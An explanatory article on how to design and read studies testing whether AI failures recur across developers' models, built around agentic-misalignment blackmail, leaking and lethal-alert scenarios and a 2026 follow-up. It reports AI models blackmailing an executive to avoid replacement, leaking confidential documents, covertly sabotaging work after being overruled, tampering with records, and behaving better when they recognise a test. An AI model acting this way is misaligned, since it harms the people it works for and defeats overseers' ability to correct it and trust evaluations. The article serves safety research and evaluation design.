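# Designing studies that test whether an AI failure occurs across developers' models

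## What a cross-developer study has to show

A cross-developer study runs the same safety test on AI models from several companies to find out whether a failure found in one also occurs in the others. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They increasingly work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The companies build their models separately and keep most of the details secret, but they train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. A fault in one company's model could therefore be specific to that model or common to all of them.

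In a hypothetical case, a company tests its newest model as an email assistant at a fictional firm. The model reads that a manager plans to replace it that afternoon, and it finds evidence in the mailbox that he is having an affair. In 30 of 100 attempts, it threatens to expose him unless he backs down. The company publishes the result, and five rivals that sell assistants for the same work want to know whether their own models might do the same.

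### What the 30 in 100 measures

The *model* is the trained network. Companies often revise a model and keep its name, so a careful report gives the *snapshot*, a fixed and dated version. The *system prompt* gives the model standing instructions before any user message. Here it might make the model the firm's email assistant and give it a goal. The *scaffold* is the software that passes emails to the model, lets it send replies and returns the results. The story, instructions, tools and documents together make up a *scenario*. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a scenario. Models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same scenario can end differently. A *judge*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether each run counts as a failure. The *failure rate* is the share of runs judged to be failures.

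Terms vary between publications. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run, "grader" for judge and "agent harness" for scaffold. It also notes that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. The 30% in the example therefore describes the combination of snapshot, system prompt, scaffold, scenario and judge, and a change to any of them could change the number.

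The rivals can repeat the test on their own models with full access to the training data and the network's internals, but they can usually test each other's models only through an *API*, the online interface that accepts a request and returns the model's answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. They contrast it with grey-box access, which exposes some internals, and white-box access, which exposes all of them and lets the tester retrain the model. Companies restrict access partly to protect trade secrets. For example, outsiders can work out facts about a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to its next words.

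A model that outsiders can only query can also change during a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists providers that switch to weaker or compressed copies of a model without disclosing it when their servers are overloaded. Researchers testing another developer's model see only its behaviour, and have to infer the reason for it from how it changes when they change the test.

### Three claims that need different evidence

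Suppose the rivals' models fail as well. A headline such as "AI assistants blackmail their users" could then mean any of three things.

The *existence claim* is that each tested model can show the failure under some condition. One genuine case per model is enough. The 30 transcripts establish the claim for the first company's model once a person has read a few and agreed that they contain blackmail. A single such transcript would establish it for a rival's model, even if it took a different prompt to produce. Refuting the claim is much harder. A model that fails on average once in 100 runs will show no failures in 100 runs about 37% of the time, and a clean result in one scenario doesn't rule out failures in others. When Anthropic ran a blackmail test much like the invented one on 16 models in 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the original prompt, but did so in 12%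 of runs after a small addition to the prompt. An existence claim does fail if the supposed cases aren't genuine, for example because the judge mistook a polite objection for a threat. Otherwise, a long and varied search that finds nothing can only make the claim improbable.

A *prevalence claim* is about how common the failure is across models and realistic scenarios. The 30 in 100 is close to useless by itself as support for such a claim, since it comes from one model in one story written to provoke trouble. Researchers would need to run many scenarios that resemble actual office work, on models they picked by a stated rule. If the company drew up 50 such scenarios and found 2 threats in 5,000 runs, it would have refuted the claim that its assistant resorts to blackmail in about a third of such work, but not the existence claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,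 from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction for exam-style tests, between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. Researchers who hunt for failures rarely have a sample of that wider population. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on newer failures in simulated workplaces, warns that the researchers aimed their search at interesting failures and that their scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were working with.

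The *prediction claim* is that an untested model will probably show the failure too. It matters most to a rival that has a model in training and must decide now whether to change anything. High failure rates in all five rivals' current models would support the claim. It would be better supported if researchers wrote down the prediction before the next few releases and then found the failure in them. Failure rates near zero in several new models would refute it, provided researchers had tried equally hard to bring the failure out.

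A prediction also has to name the range of scenarios it covers, because developers react to published tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas similar to the test. It still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Predicting a broader weakness in Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have been more accurate than predicting blackmail in the original scenario.

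### When several models fail together

Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that misbehaviour in a single model might be an aberration, while misbehaviour in several suggests something more systematic. That is sensible, but if four of the five rivals' models also make threats, the systematic cause could lie in how companies train models, in the scenario, or in the judge.

A common cause in training is plausible because models from different companies make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated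 Failure Across Language Models*, found agreement above chance among 38 more recent models, though it was about half as strong between models whose writing had the least structure in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation comes from how error is calculated, since each error is the forecast minus the same real-world outcome. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar network design as possible causes.

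One experiment tested behavior closer to blackmail than wrong exam answers are. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with one acceptable and one harmful option. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out, and 9% for the model trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI systems. Later safety training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them.

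Every large developer trains on web text, so this cause could affect all of their models. Kutasov and colleagues give a compatible explanation for Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail scenario: its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier, most likely from science fiction. Neither result shows that the same thing happened at another company. The models in the experiment were small and chose between two written options, and outsiders cannot inspect another developer's safety training for the same gap.

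The scenario might instead push almost any model the same way. The emails in Anthropic's scenario implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that the board was out of reach, so blackmail looked like the only option left. Anthropic conceded that putting the affair right beside the threat of replacement may have nudged models into using it, by suggesting that it was there to be used. In control runs with neither the threat nor the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the embarrassing emails were not enough by themselves. But those runs removed the motive without adding an honest alternative to blackmail. To find out how much the lack of an alternative matters, a study has to keep the threat and provide one.

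A biased judge can make a failure appear in several developers' models when none of them has it. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of every 100 harmless transcripts, six models that never fail will each show a failure rate of about 10%, and the first company's measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, reports that style can sway judges that are themselves language models, and that these judges may favour answers from related models. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

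Researchers still disagree about how large the favouritism is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which judges seemed to prefer their own answers and traced on average 89.6% of the effect to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. Whatever the size of the effect, people should score a sample of transcripts from every model and compare their verdicts with the judge's, model by model, because a judge that is accurate on one company's transcripts may be poor on another's.

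### When only one model fails

Suppose that all five rivals' models have failure rates near zero. The rivals would like to believe that their models are better, and they may be right, since companies train their models differently. A real difference would be good news and worth understanding, because other companies could copy whatever caused it.

Before accepting that a rival's model fails less often, researchers have to check how hard testers pushed each model. *Elicitation*, the work testers put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's behaviour or ability, is seldom equal. The company that first reported the failure probably rewrote its scenario many times while watching its own model, and kept the versions that produced the failure. Anthropic did this with two Claude models in 2025 and said it had not searched for scenarios to which other companies' models were especially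 prone. A low rate for a rival's model may therefore mean only that nobody looked for the wording that would trigger the failure.

Giving every model the same prompt does not fully solve this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, recommends always scoring all models identically. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model could do. The guidance is for tests of ability, but the same reasoning applies to tests of misbehaviour.

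The other possibility is that the rivals' models recognised the test. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, can change what a model does. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. If those statements reflect what drives the behaviour, evaluation awareness could badly distort comparisons between companies. If two models both followed these percentages, but one spotted the test in 90% of runs and the other in 10%, their measured failure rates would be about 11% and 50%, even though they act the same way when they believe a situation is real.

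*SayDo* (2026), a newer study, found a smaller difference in the same direction. In its robot-control tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it wrote that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Neither study assigned suspicion at random, so the runs that aroused it may have differed in other ways. The absence of written suspicion is also poor evidence that a model didn't recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing so, and some companies' models return little of their reasoning through the API. The GPT models in *SayDo* returned their reasoning too rarely for a firm estimate.

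### How precise one failure rate is

Chance is the remaining explanation for a gap between two models, and the only one that a standard formula can handle. If the company repeated its 100 runs tomorrow, it would probably not get exactly 30 failures again. A *confidence interval* expresses how far off the measured rate could be for that reason alone. The usual recipe, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language-model tests, begins with the standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation:

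√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.046

Going 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 39%. The "95%" means that if the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

The recipe gives misleading intervals for rare failures. With 0 failures in 100 runs, its interval has zero width, as if the company had proved that its model never fails. The Wilson interval, a refinement that many safety studies use, avoids this by including every true failure rate under which the observed count would not be surprising. For 30 failures in 100 runs, it runs from about 22% to 40%, and for 0 in 100, from zero to almost 4%. It is very wide when there are few runs. For 6 failures in 20, which is also 30%, it runs from about 15% to 52%.

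More runs narrow the interval only around the rate at which this snapshot fails in this scenario according to this judge. With 3,000 failures in 10,000 runs, the interval would span less than two percentage points, but the company would know no more about a second scenario. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9 of 100 runs, for a Wilson interval of about 5% to 16%. In another scenario from the same study, where it could leak confidential documents to a competitor, it did so in 76 of 100 runs. The interval also doesn't account for errors by the judge, as Lynch and colleagues state about their own charts. Measuring variation between scenarios and between developers requires a study with many of each.

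## The sixteen-model blackmail study and its rerun on twenty-two models

Anthropic's blackmail study of June 2025 tested many models in very few scenarios. Anthropic ran 16 models from seven developers through variations on two main stories, with 100 runs per model in each condition. Most of the models blackmailed a fictional executive. In 2026, other researchers reran the test on 22 models and found blackmail rates near zero for some companies' models and above 90% for others.

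### How Anthropic built the test

Anthropic began with Claude Sonnet 3.6 operating a simulated desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. The model played Alex, an assistant that oversees a fictional company's email, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. As in the invented example, it read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it sent him a veiled threat. Desktop control was too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments, so in the main study Anthropic gave each model the emails as text in a single prompt and asked it to reason about its next step before acting.

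Anthropic tuned the prompts on two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4. In a comment that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, lead author Aengus Lynch described going through hundreds of prompts. The revisions ruled out persuasion and an appeal to the board, and implied that the executive's likely successors agreed with him, so getting him dismissed would not help. Anthropic forced the choice deliberately, because misbehaviour then takes the form of a single act that is easy to count and compare across models. The drawback is that the resulting rates describe how models behave when they have almost nothing else to try.

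The experiment then varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. To remove the threat, the researchers added emails stating plainly that the model would stay. To remove the conflict, they gave the model no goal and said its replacement would perform better and have the same priorities. In the second story, a competitor asked the model for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. In a third, more extreme story, the model could cause an executive's death by interfering with an emergency alert.

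Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the transcripts, with help from some fixed text-matching rules. The definition of blackmail was fairly narrow. In one run, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about the affair under a false pretext, which Anthropic describes as a harmful act other than direct blackmail.

A later investigation shows that a narrow definition of blackmail can miss many cases. In *Prism*, Thomson had an AI research agent study the public version of the test using 120 runs of GPT-4.1. The built-in scorer flagged all 72 runs in which the model pressured the executive himself, but none of the 39 in which it applied pressure only through someone else. If one company's models tend to use indirect pressure, that scorer will make them look safer than they are. The agent also deleted the lines that encourage the model to act independently. GPT-4.1 still used the affair as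 leverage in 85 to 90% of runs under every version of the prompt, so those lines do not explain its high rate.

### What the sixteen models established

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model blackmailed the executive or leaked the documents.

| Developer | Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
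| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
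| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |

Anthropic concluded that the consistency across providers suggests a more fundamental risk from language-model agents rather than a quirk of any one company's approach. It is right to infer that the cause isn't specific to one company. Nobody tuned the prompts on Gemini, so its 96% blackmail rate shows that the scenario transferred to a model it was not built for, which a fault peculiar to Claude could not explain. The results also support the claim that this kind of failure exists in models from all seven developers, since even Meta's model leaked documents in 44 of 100 runs.

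The second half goes beyond the data. All 16 models read nearly the same emails, so the scenario itself could be the common cause. The models are also fewer independent cases than they appear, because seven came from Anthropic. xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba contributed one each, and with a single model per company, the effects of the company's methods can't be separated from the peculiarities of that model. Models from the same company can differ widely, as Anthropic's did, with blackmail rates from 10% to 96%.

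Consistency across developers also depends on the condition. With the threat alone, Google's two models blackmailed in 73% and 78% of runs and OpenAI's three in 0%, 0% and 6%. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 leaked documents in 99% of runs when it had a conflicting goal, so someone who saw only the threat results would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had avoided the problem.

Small changes to the instructions also mattered. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking story, and its leaking rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy. Explicitly telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

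The study doesn't show how common this behaviour is in real deployments, and Anthropic didn't claim that it does. Anthropic knew of no real cases and didn't expect such situations to be common. It noted that real workplaces usually offer more options than failure or harm, and it called the lethal scenario extremely contrived. It also said that realistic scenarios might produce higher rates, because Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more when the model stated that the situation was real.

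The study gave only a reason to predict that the next models trained in similar ways would show the same failure. Testing that prediction required newer models.

### The rerun

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes the first part of the rerun, which tested seven small models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers used Anthropic's published code and had GPT-4o judge the results. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Mistral's Ministral 8B in 18%, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 3%. Three of the seven models never blackmailed.

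Ministral considered using the affair in its reasoning in 99 of 100 runs but resorted to blackmail in only 18. When the researchers added three lines saying that all strategies were acceptable, including using personal information, its blackmail rate rose to 68%. The original 18% was therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave under looser instructions. The same lines raised the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 only from 0% to 1%.

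The researchers then extended the work to 22 models from nine developers, adding the leaking and lethal scenarios. They wrote five versions of the instructions:

- the original wording
- an added safety instruction
- a statement that a compliance team would review the model's actions
- a statement that no human would review them
- the permissive lines

In the rerun, the researchers ran each condition they tested 100 times. A complete grid of 22 models, three scenarios and five instructions would have taken 33,000 runs, and they classified about 7,000, roughly a fifth. They tested all 22 models for blackmail but only ten in the leaking and lethal scenarios.

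Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs in every condition tested, even when told that nobody would check. Under the original instructions, the rate was 94% for DeepSeek V3.2, 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 99% for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1's rate was 91%, up from 80% in 2025, which may reflect the different judge or a change in the model served under that name.

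This amounts to an unplanned test of the prediction claim. Someone who predicted in June 2025 that the companies' next models would blackmail in this scenario would have been right about DeepSeek and Google and wrong about Anthropic and OpenAI. Which company made a model was a fairly weak predictor of its blackmail rate in 2025, but a strong one for the newest models in the rerun. The scenario stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain the gap that opened between companies.

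The choice of instructions could still mislead anyone comparing two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro looked almost identical under the original wording, at 95% and 99%, but with the safety instruction Flash fell to 10% and Pro only to 64%. A buyer who plans to write careful instructions would want the comparison that includes the safety instruction.

### Rankings that change with the scenario

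The next table shows failure rates for seven of the models under the original instructions, in percent.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking | Lethal scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 49 | 11 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 | 98 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28 | 78 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 97 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 54 | 91 |

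Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had a blackmail rate of zero, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it leaked documents in about half its runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a rate of 71% on blackmail but only 4% in the lethal scenario. It did much worse than Gemma 3 12B on the first measure and much better on the second. Chance cannot explain differences this large. With 100 runs, the Wilson interval for Qwen's blackmail rate ends below 4%, while the interval for its leaking rate starts at 39%.

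Qwen's zero blackmail rate may reflect limited ability much more than restraint. To blackmail the executive, a model has to connect the affair in one email with the replacement plan in another, recognize that it could use the affair to stop the plan, and write a threat. In the leaking story, a competitor asks for the documents and the model only has to send them. Qwen's reasoning mentioned the affair as leverage in just 8 of its 100 blackmail runs. The researchers had first attributed its score to limited ability, and the leaking result showed that the limit applied only to blackmail.

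Kimi often blackmails, so inability doesn't explain its low rate in the lethal scenario. It may refrain because the act is too serious, or because the story looks more like a test. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute such differences to severity alone, because the three stories also differ in their emails, characters, tools and judging instructions.

Anthropic's 2025 data contain the same problem. The correlation between the 16 models' rankings for blackmail and for leaking is about 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude Opus 4 tied for first in blackmail and came ninth in leaking. However, the blackmail ranking used models given two motives, a conflicting goal and a threat, while the leaking ranking used models given only the conflicting goal. When Anthropic gave Opus 4 both motives in the leaking story, its rate rose from 57% to 96%, the same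 as for blackmail. For that model, the missing threat accounts for the drop, rather than the change of story. A study that compares scenarios has to keep the motive constant.

Each scenario also needs its own control runs without any motive. A model that sends confidential files to anyone who asks has a different fault from one that harms its employer to protect a goal. In Anthropic's controls, only one model leaked anything, and only in one run. For the lethal scenario, Anthropic left out six of the 16 models, including those from Meta and Alibaba, because each cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs and had probably misunderstood the situation. Qwen 2.5 7B's 11% in the lethal scenario needs the same check before it counts as evidence of a motive.

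Versions of the same scenario can produce quite different blackmail rates. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 65% of runs when the executive's secret was an affair and in 36% when it was bribery.

Developers worry more broadly that a model will be willing to harm people or its employer when a goal or the model's own operation is at stake. One scenario can show that a model has some of this willingness. But a clean result in one scenario can't show that a model lacks it, as Qwen's results illustrate, and a high rate doesn't show how far it extends, as Kimi's illustrate. Averaging across scenarios doesn't solve this. Qwen's three rates average 20%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but that margin covers only these three scenarios, and a fourth could easily give 0% or 60%.

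### Two readings of the near-zero scores

The newer Claude and GPT models may score low because training has made them safer, or because they recognise that they are being tested, perhaps even recognising this particular test. Anthropic published the code and journalists covered the results widely, so later models may have learned from both. When test material gets into the training data, which researchers call *contamination*, the test no longer measures how a model behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

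Anthropic's training experiments favour the first reading, at least for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined a temptation much like those in the test. This lowered its average failure rate across blackmail and two related tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the responses cut the rate to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant only advises a user facing a dilemma worked about as well with far less text. A model can evidently reach a near-zero failure rate without having read about the test.

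Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its near-zero blackmail rate from training on dilemmas similar to the test. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained this way. In Anthropic's experiments, such training did not improve results on a separate set of audits, whereas training on the advice conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail. The low scores are weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 would behave in other situations, but better evidence for the later models, because their training was less like the test.

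There is also strong evidence that models recognise the test. In a published transcript from the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the blackmail scenario as a test, names the ways it applies pressure, and refuses. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an enlarged version of the test. In a passage of its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often wrote that it was being tested, and that the many prompts were variants of three core stories. Haiku 4.5 cannot have read about the published scenario in its initial training, so it did not learn to recognise the test from press coverage. It may have learned to do so from the similar scenarios in its later training, or the stories may look artificial.

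Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with that model, describes an attempt to measure how much recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 had acted deceptively only twice across about 52,000 prompts from the enlarged test. The researchers then found patterns of activity inside the network associated with ideas such as fiction, fakery and testing, and weakened them while the model ran. In 100 artificial scenarios, the unaltered model remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. With some of the patterns weakened, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Weakening ten random patterns by the same amount produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

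Other scenarios gave smaller effects. In a set about sabotaging research, the altered model misbehaved in a few percent of cases, while Sonnet 4 did so in over 40%. In a set about financial crime, the altered model never misbehaved. Anthropic concluded that recognition of the test explains only part of the improvement. That seems right, but the 100 scenarios closely resembled some of Sonnet 4.5's training material, so narrow training could have kept its rate low even after the researchers weakened that recognition. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use internally, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

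There is less evidence about other developers' models than about Anthropic's. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication with four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of them took the harmful action in 48 runs of the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The paper suggests that these scenarios have been public for so long that all three companies' training methods now produce refusals, and it calls for less public ones. However, with only six runs per model in each scenario, the replication could have missed a model that fails a third of the time.

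Publicity alone is also a weak explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out long after the scenario became famous and still blackmailed in at least 95% of runs. Exposure to the scenario might even make blackmail more likely. The small models that Tice and colleagues trained chose harmful options more often when their training text included ordinary discussion of AI, and that discussion now includes many accounts of AI assistants blackmailing people.

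### An experiment that would separate them

A study could distinguish these explanations by running the published story alongside several unpublished ones with the same structure: a goal, a threat, a tempting secret and no easy way out. A model that has learned only this test should score near zero on the published story and much higher on the others, while a model whose training has made it safer in general should score low on all of them.

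A model that recognises tests in general would also score low on all of them. To detect that, researchers need to vary how much the situation looks like a test while keeping the temptation the same. They could spread the same emails over a long session of routine office work, so that the affair and the replacement plan no longer appear side by side. Developers can also weaken the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the blackmail rate stayed near zero throughout, that would be good evidence of better training, but if it rose as the signs of a test disappeared, that would show that recognition had kept it down.

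The study should include an older model known to fail, such as GPT-4.1. If that model also scores near zero on a new story, the story is too weak to reveal the failure, and other models' zeros on it are not evidence that they would avoid it. Using the wider scoring from Thomson's study, which counts pressure through third parties, would also prevent a model from scoring zero when it applies pressure that way. Claude Opus 4.6 used no leverage of any kind under that scoring, so the narrower scoring does not explain its zero on the original story.

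The opposite test is possible on DeepSeek V3.2 because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Outside researchers could strengthen the patterns in the model associated with testing and run the original scenario again. If the model's blackmail rate fell from 94% to near zero while random changes of the same size left it high, recognizing a test would be enough to produce a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models. If the rate barely moved, the case for a real difference in training would be much stronger.

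New stories soon stop being new because researchers have to send them through each company's API, where the company may be able to read them, and publishing the results exposes them to everyone else. Anthropic's openness let others run a 22-model study for about $440, but it also made the test less useful for every model trained afterwards. One compromise is to publish some of the stories for replication and keep the rest for future models. Lynch and colleagues studied different failures in their 2026 follow-up.

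## Unequal elicitation: Anthropic's summer 2026 study and the 2025 exchange with OpenAI

Anthropic wrote its blackmail emails while watching how two Claude models responded, then gave the same emails to every other company's models. Lynch and colleagues also faced the problem of unequal elicitation in summer 2026, when they searched for new failures in models from six developers. They warn that a model may look good in their charts only because nobody found the version of the test that would make it fail. Tests can also be unequal in more than wording. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used different reasoning settings, different tools and scenarios that each company had developed around its own models.

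### A search, then a count

The summer 2026 study had two stages. In the first, the researchers imagined jobs in which an AI agent could do serious damage and wrote them up as scenarios. They tried these on a few models, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios. Once a scenario produced a clear failure, they stopped changing it and ran it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, in which a language model called the *auditor* plays the people in the scenario and responds to what the tested model does, so every model got the same plot but not exactly the same messages. GPT-5.5 then sorted each transcript into an outcome category.

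The charts give a 95% Wilson interval for each rate. If *p* is the observed share of failures, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The z² terms pull the estimate towards 50%, more strongly with fewer runs. For 11 failures in 20 runs, the interval is 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a model repeats a behaviour, but not to rank models by how often they do it.

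In one scenario, the model is a research agent at a fictional AI company. It has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work and presented it as routine in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs.

Open defiance, in which a model interfered without permission but told the team, was much more common. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in another 8 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, Kimi K2.6 in 10, and Claude Opus 4.7, which interfered least, in 2. The study therefore supports the existence claim for unauthorised interference in all 12 models, but for covert interference only in Gemini 3.1 Pro and, based on one run, Kimi K2.6.

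### How tuning on one model biases the comparison

The researchers had developed this scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call the resulting bias "adverse selection" and present the chart as evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro in this setting, not as a ranking of models.

A simple case shows how large such a bias can be. Suppose that models A and B are equally prone to some failure. How often each one fails depends on the wording of the scenario, and over all possible wordings its failure rate is spread evenly from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20%. A researcher tries 20 wordings on A and keeps the one with the highest rate. Twenty random points divide the range into 21 gaps, which are equal on average, so the highest point lies on average one gap below the top:

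40% × 20/21 ≈ 38%

The researcher then runs that wording on B. If the wordings that make A fail are no more likely than others to make B fail, B's failure rate will average 20%. A will appear to fail almost twice as often as B, even though the two models are equally safe.

More runs do not remove this bias, because A does fail 38% of the time with that wording. Fresh runs do correct a separate error, which arises when researchers choose a wording and measure its effect on the same runs. Even a small search produces the bias, since the best of just five wordings averages 33%. The bias shrinks when the two models respond to wording in similar ways. If half of the 18-point increase carried over to B, B's rate would average 29%. If the models responded identically, both would reach 38% and the comparison would be fair, although both figures would still exaggerate how often the models fail under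 a typical wording.

How failure rates vary between wordings determines whether this could explain 11 covert runs in 20 against 0 in 200. With the even spread from 0% to 40%, an untuned model has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. The chance that ten such models would all do so is less than one in a billion.

But suppose that each model acts covertly in 55% of runs under one wording in 20 and never under the rest, and that the wordings that trigger this are unrelated between models. Someone who tries 20 wordings on one model has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. Ten other models that are equally prone to the failure then have a 60% chance of all scoring zero on that wording. The resulting chart could therefore look much like the published one even if the models had the same overall tendency to act covertly.

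Some evidence counts against the rare-trigger explanation, at least for Gemini. Lynch and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro act covertly in quite different stories, including one about a security agent and another about an agent facing shutdown, so its failure doesn't seem to depend on one particular wording. The fairest comparison in the chart is with Claude Opus 4.5, because the researchers worked on that model too. If the two models had the same rate of covert action in the final scenario, all 11 covert runs would come from Gemini by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the researchers may have kept this version of the scenario because it worked on Gemini. To judge how much weight to give Opus 4.5's zero covert runs, a reader would need to know how many other versions the researchers tried on it without success.

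### When the bias runs the other way

Knowing which model a scenario was developed on can also strengthen a result. In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. The researchers developed it mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for DeepSeek V4 and 19 for Grok 4.3. Tuning on Opus 4.5 should have raised its rate relative to theirs, so it can't easily explain why theirs are so much higher. However, the researchers may have been tuning for a different behavior. They counted record tampering because it was the clearest harm in the story, but some models failed in the opposite way, by leaking the founder's files to warn his victims.

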